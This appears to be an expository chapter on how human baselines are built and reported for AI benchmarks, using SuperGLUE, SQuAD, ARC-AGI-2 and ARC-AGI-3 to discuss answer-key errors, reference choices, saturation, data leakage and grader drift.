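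The baseline matters less when the model is close to the upper bound. A model that scores 93% would get a normalised score between 89% and 95% with the same three baselines. The formula is least useful when the baseline and the upper bound are only a few points apart, because sampling error can move the result by more than 100 points. A designer who publishes a normalised score should also give the three original percentages and repeat the calculation at both ends of the baseline's confidence interval.

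### SuperGLUE and SQuAD as a test of past claims

By 2023, language systems had overtaken the published human scores on several well-known benchmarks. Humans ranked eighth on the leaderboard of SuperGLUE, a collection of ten English language tasks, and 30th on SQuAD 2.0's. Declerck and colleagues checked how researchers had obtained these human scores. The table compares the human score on each SuperGLUE task with the best score among the benchmark's five leading systems.

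| Task | People | Best system | Share of test set given to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 89.0 | 92.4 | 3% |
| CB (what a speaker is committed to) | 95.8 | 98.6 | 40% |
| COPA (the more plausible alternative) | 100 | 99.4 | 20% |
| MultiRC (questions about several sentences) | 81.8 | 89.6 | 100% |
| ReCoRD (reading with common sense) | 91.7 | 96.4 | 100% |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 93.6 | 96.0 | 17% |
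| WiC (word senses) | 80.0 | 77.7 | 21% |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 100 | 98.6 | 100% |
| AX-g (pronouns and gender) | 99.3 | 100 | 28% |
| AX-b (mixed diagnostic items) | 76.6 | 72.9 | 9% |

Systems outscored people on six of the ten tasks. They also led on exact match by 8.3 points on the original SQuAD and 4.1 on SQuAD 2.0. But the human scores don't all measure the same thing. The WiC score is an average of individual scores, while most of the others come from majority votes. The original SQuAD score measures how well one worker's answers matched the others'. Annotators' pay ranged from $3.60 an hour for ReCoRD to $23.75 for the six tasks that SuperGLUE's designers tested themselves, and nobody reported what MultiRC's four annotators earned.

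Many answer keys were also doubtful. In one MultiRC item, the question is how old an art collector was when he died at 81. The key lists "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct, but "81" and "80" as incorrect. At a conference, Declerck and colleagues asked 25 people to judge six WiC items, and the majority disagreed with the key on three. We can't estimate the whole task's error rate from these six items, because at least some came from a list of items that the researchers already considered problematic.

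According to the critique, these faults lowered people's scores and so favoured the systems in the comparison. Some did, but others raised people's scores. For those six tasks, SuperGLUE's designers admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median in training, then took the majority vote of five workers. Both choices raised the human score above a typical worker's. The objection to low pay is the weakest, because most studies find little connection between pay and answer quality.

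Chance could explain most of the differences between the system and people, whichever is ahead. The system leads by 3.4 points on BoolQ, but the human score there comes from only 100 answers and has a margin of error of about six points. The system's leads on MultiRC, ReCoRD and perhaps RTE look too large to be due to luck in the choice of items. Its other leads do not, and neither do any of the four leads people hold. MultiRC is also the task with the contradictory answer keys, and ReCoRD is the one with the lowest known pay.

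Declerck and colleagues also question how the systems got their scores. They cite a study of WebQuestions, a question-answering benchmark, in which a language model's accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% on items whose questions and answers were both absent from its training data. Another study kept only the items in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, on which five annotators all agreed. The gap between people and systems widened in people's favour by more than three points on average. This is partly because the selection removes items on which people disagreed. But on some tasks the systems also scored lower on these clear items than on the full set, which suggests that they had learned quirks of the data.

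The critique shows that the published scores couldn't support claims of superhuman language understanding. Declerck and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show people were better. Its description of the systems is also out of date. In 2023, systems trained for each task held the record scores, while ChatGPT scored only 58% on COPA, where guessing scores 50%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) mentions that the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. The shortcuts earlier models took on SuperGLUE are a poor reason to doubt today's models.

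The objections to the human scores still hold because they don't depend on how strong the models are. A vote of five people on 100 items is no more accurate now than it was in 2019. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has since included part of the remedy in its reporting rules.

### ARC-AGI-3's human reference

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, builds the human reference into every score, whereas in most benchmarks a reader can understand the model's score without the human one. It consists of 135 small games, each divided into levels. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many moves each one takes. Only actions that affect the game count as moves, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

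If the human reference for a level is h moves and the model takes a moves, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

up to a fixed maximum. A model that takes twice as many moves as the reference gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

The first version took h from the second-best of about ten first-time players and capped each level's score at 100%. ARC Prize soon found two problems. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out a short solution, so the reference depended on that player's luck. Also, a player who easily beat the reference on every level but one still scored less than 100% overall, because the extra efficiency didn't count above the cap.

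In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median player among those who completed the level as the reference, and raised the cap to 115%. With an even number of players, it uses the slower of the middle two. If five people complete a level in 20, 25, 40, 50 and 80 moves, the reference rises from 25 to 40 moves, and a model that takes 50 moves scores 64% instead of 25%. ARC Prize reports that in practice the two changes together raised scores by only about half a point, for people as well as for AI.

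One reason may be that the new rule often selects the same player as the old one. If players are ranked separately on each level, the median under ARC Prize's definition is the second-best result when only two or three people complete the level. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished, so luck affects the reference on the last and most heavily weighted levels of those games as much as before.

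The models' published scores don't show the effect of the new rule alone. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the launch scores, and the April revision of the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives new ones. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50% and moved from third place to first, while GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. An easier reference shouldn't lower any model's score, so something else must have changed, perhaps the runs.

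### What 100% means on this scale

The reference leaves out everyone who failed the level, so a score of 100% does not represent the performance of an ordinary person. momom2, a pseudonymous forum commenter, objects to this and calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" basically p-hacking, meaning that the designers chose the analysis to get the result they wanted. That accusation goes too far, since ARC Prize states its selection rule openly, but the two percentages do measure different things. The first is the share of games that at least two people finished, and the second is an efficiency score.

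ARC Prize's published counts of plays and completions for each public game show how far a typical participant was from 100%. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Five of the games had exactly ten players, and the listed results show how many levels each player completed. Even if all of them had played with perfect efficiency, their average score on those games could not have exceeded about 67%. The public games are easier than the private ones used to test models, so the average participant would probably score lower on the private games.

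ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the first strong result, a score of 62.7% on the semi-private games in September 2026. The model may be as good as the average human participant or better, even though its score looks well short of human performance.

The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI had complained in July that the standard harness held GPT-5.6 Sol back, and reported that enabling these two features tripled its score. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the second harness is arguably closer to the human test. A third harness let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, which the human participants couldn't do. ARC Prize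 attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

A human-relative score can also hide which part of the task is difficult. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an AI agent completed 143 of the 183 levels in the public games. It matched or beat the human reference on 66% of those completed levels and used 23% fewer moves than the reference on the median level, but its overall score was 59.4%. The agent was efficient but failed to finish some games, and a slower agent that finished every game could get the same score.

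The score stops distinguishing between models near the top of the scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% at its highest reasoning setting with its hidden reasoning preserved. It used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The score does not reflect how few moves it used, which supports momom2's other complaint, that the metric hides performance above the human level. The number of moves per level is still informative after the overall score has reached its maximum.

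### How a human score ages

A human score describes how one group of people did on a test at one time, and it can become less useful within months as models improve. When ARC-AGI-3's human reference was designed, every leading model scored below 1%. Six months later, one had reached 99.9%. By December 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with a downloadable model running offline on one graphics card for nine hours.

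ARC-AGI-2 became outdated almost as quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition score on the benchmark's private puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The winning score is now above every published estimate for the average person and below only the panel's 100%, which no individual achieved. The choice of human figure hardly mattered when models scored 24%, but it now determines whether the winner is above or below the human score.

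Items also leak into training data, which raises models' scores but leaves the old human score unchanged. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a sign of this in Gemini 3. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle given as a grid of numbers, the model referred to the numbers by the colours ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. This suggests that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material, but it doesn't show that the model had memorised any private puzzle.

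Leaks can spoil later human tests too. During the preview of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize collected results from people who played on its website, but decided not to use them for the human reference because some players might have played anonymously before logging in. Their first recorded game might therefore not have been their first. A designer who wants to repeat a human baseline on a public benchmark also can't be sure that participants are seeing the questions for the first time.

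Answer keys can go out of date, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out. If an item asks who holds a record and somebody has since broken it, a participant tested today loses a point for knowing the new answer. Comparing today's model with people tested five years ago then penalises the model for being up to date. The designer can either add a date to the question, or retire the item and recalculate the human and model scores without it.

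People's judgments also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied votes on Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose at a rate of about 21 percentage points a year, from a base of 17.1%. These votes are opinions about quality, so the effect is probably much smaller for a baseline with clear answer keys. But where graders have discretion, a 2026 panel may be stricter than a 2023 panel. If the 2023 panel graded the people and the 2026 panel grades the model, part of the difference between the scores may come from the graders.

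The study recommends keeping fixed references in the evaluation over time. For a baseline, that means storing the participants' original answers and having new graders mark a sample of them alongside the model's. A designer can detect changes in the population by giving some of the old items to a small new group. Declerck and colleagues advise refreshing test sets occasionally, which deals with leaks, but people then have to be scored on the new items too.

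### When a rough baseline is enough

Few designers can afford all this, and often they don't need to. If the gap between people and models is large enough, no plausible correction to the baseline will close it. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, no model scored above 1%, while people completed at least roughly a fifth of their attempts, since at least two of the ten or so people who tried each private game finished it. Paying for a thousand participants would have made the human figure more precise without changing the conclusion.

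A designer can check whether a rough baseline is good enough for a claim by recalculating the comparison with the baseline least favourable to that claim that the data allow, such as the lower end of the confidence interval when people are ahead, or the specialists' score when the model is. If the order stays the same, the rough baseline is good enough, though it may not be for the next model. For example, the human data that settled the comparison in March 2026 can't show whether GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% is above or below the average participant's score.

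A rough baseline is also enough to show that items are solvable. If two of ten people finish a game under honest conditions, the game is solvable, even if the other eight give up.
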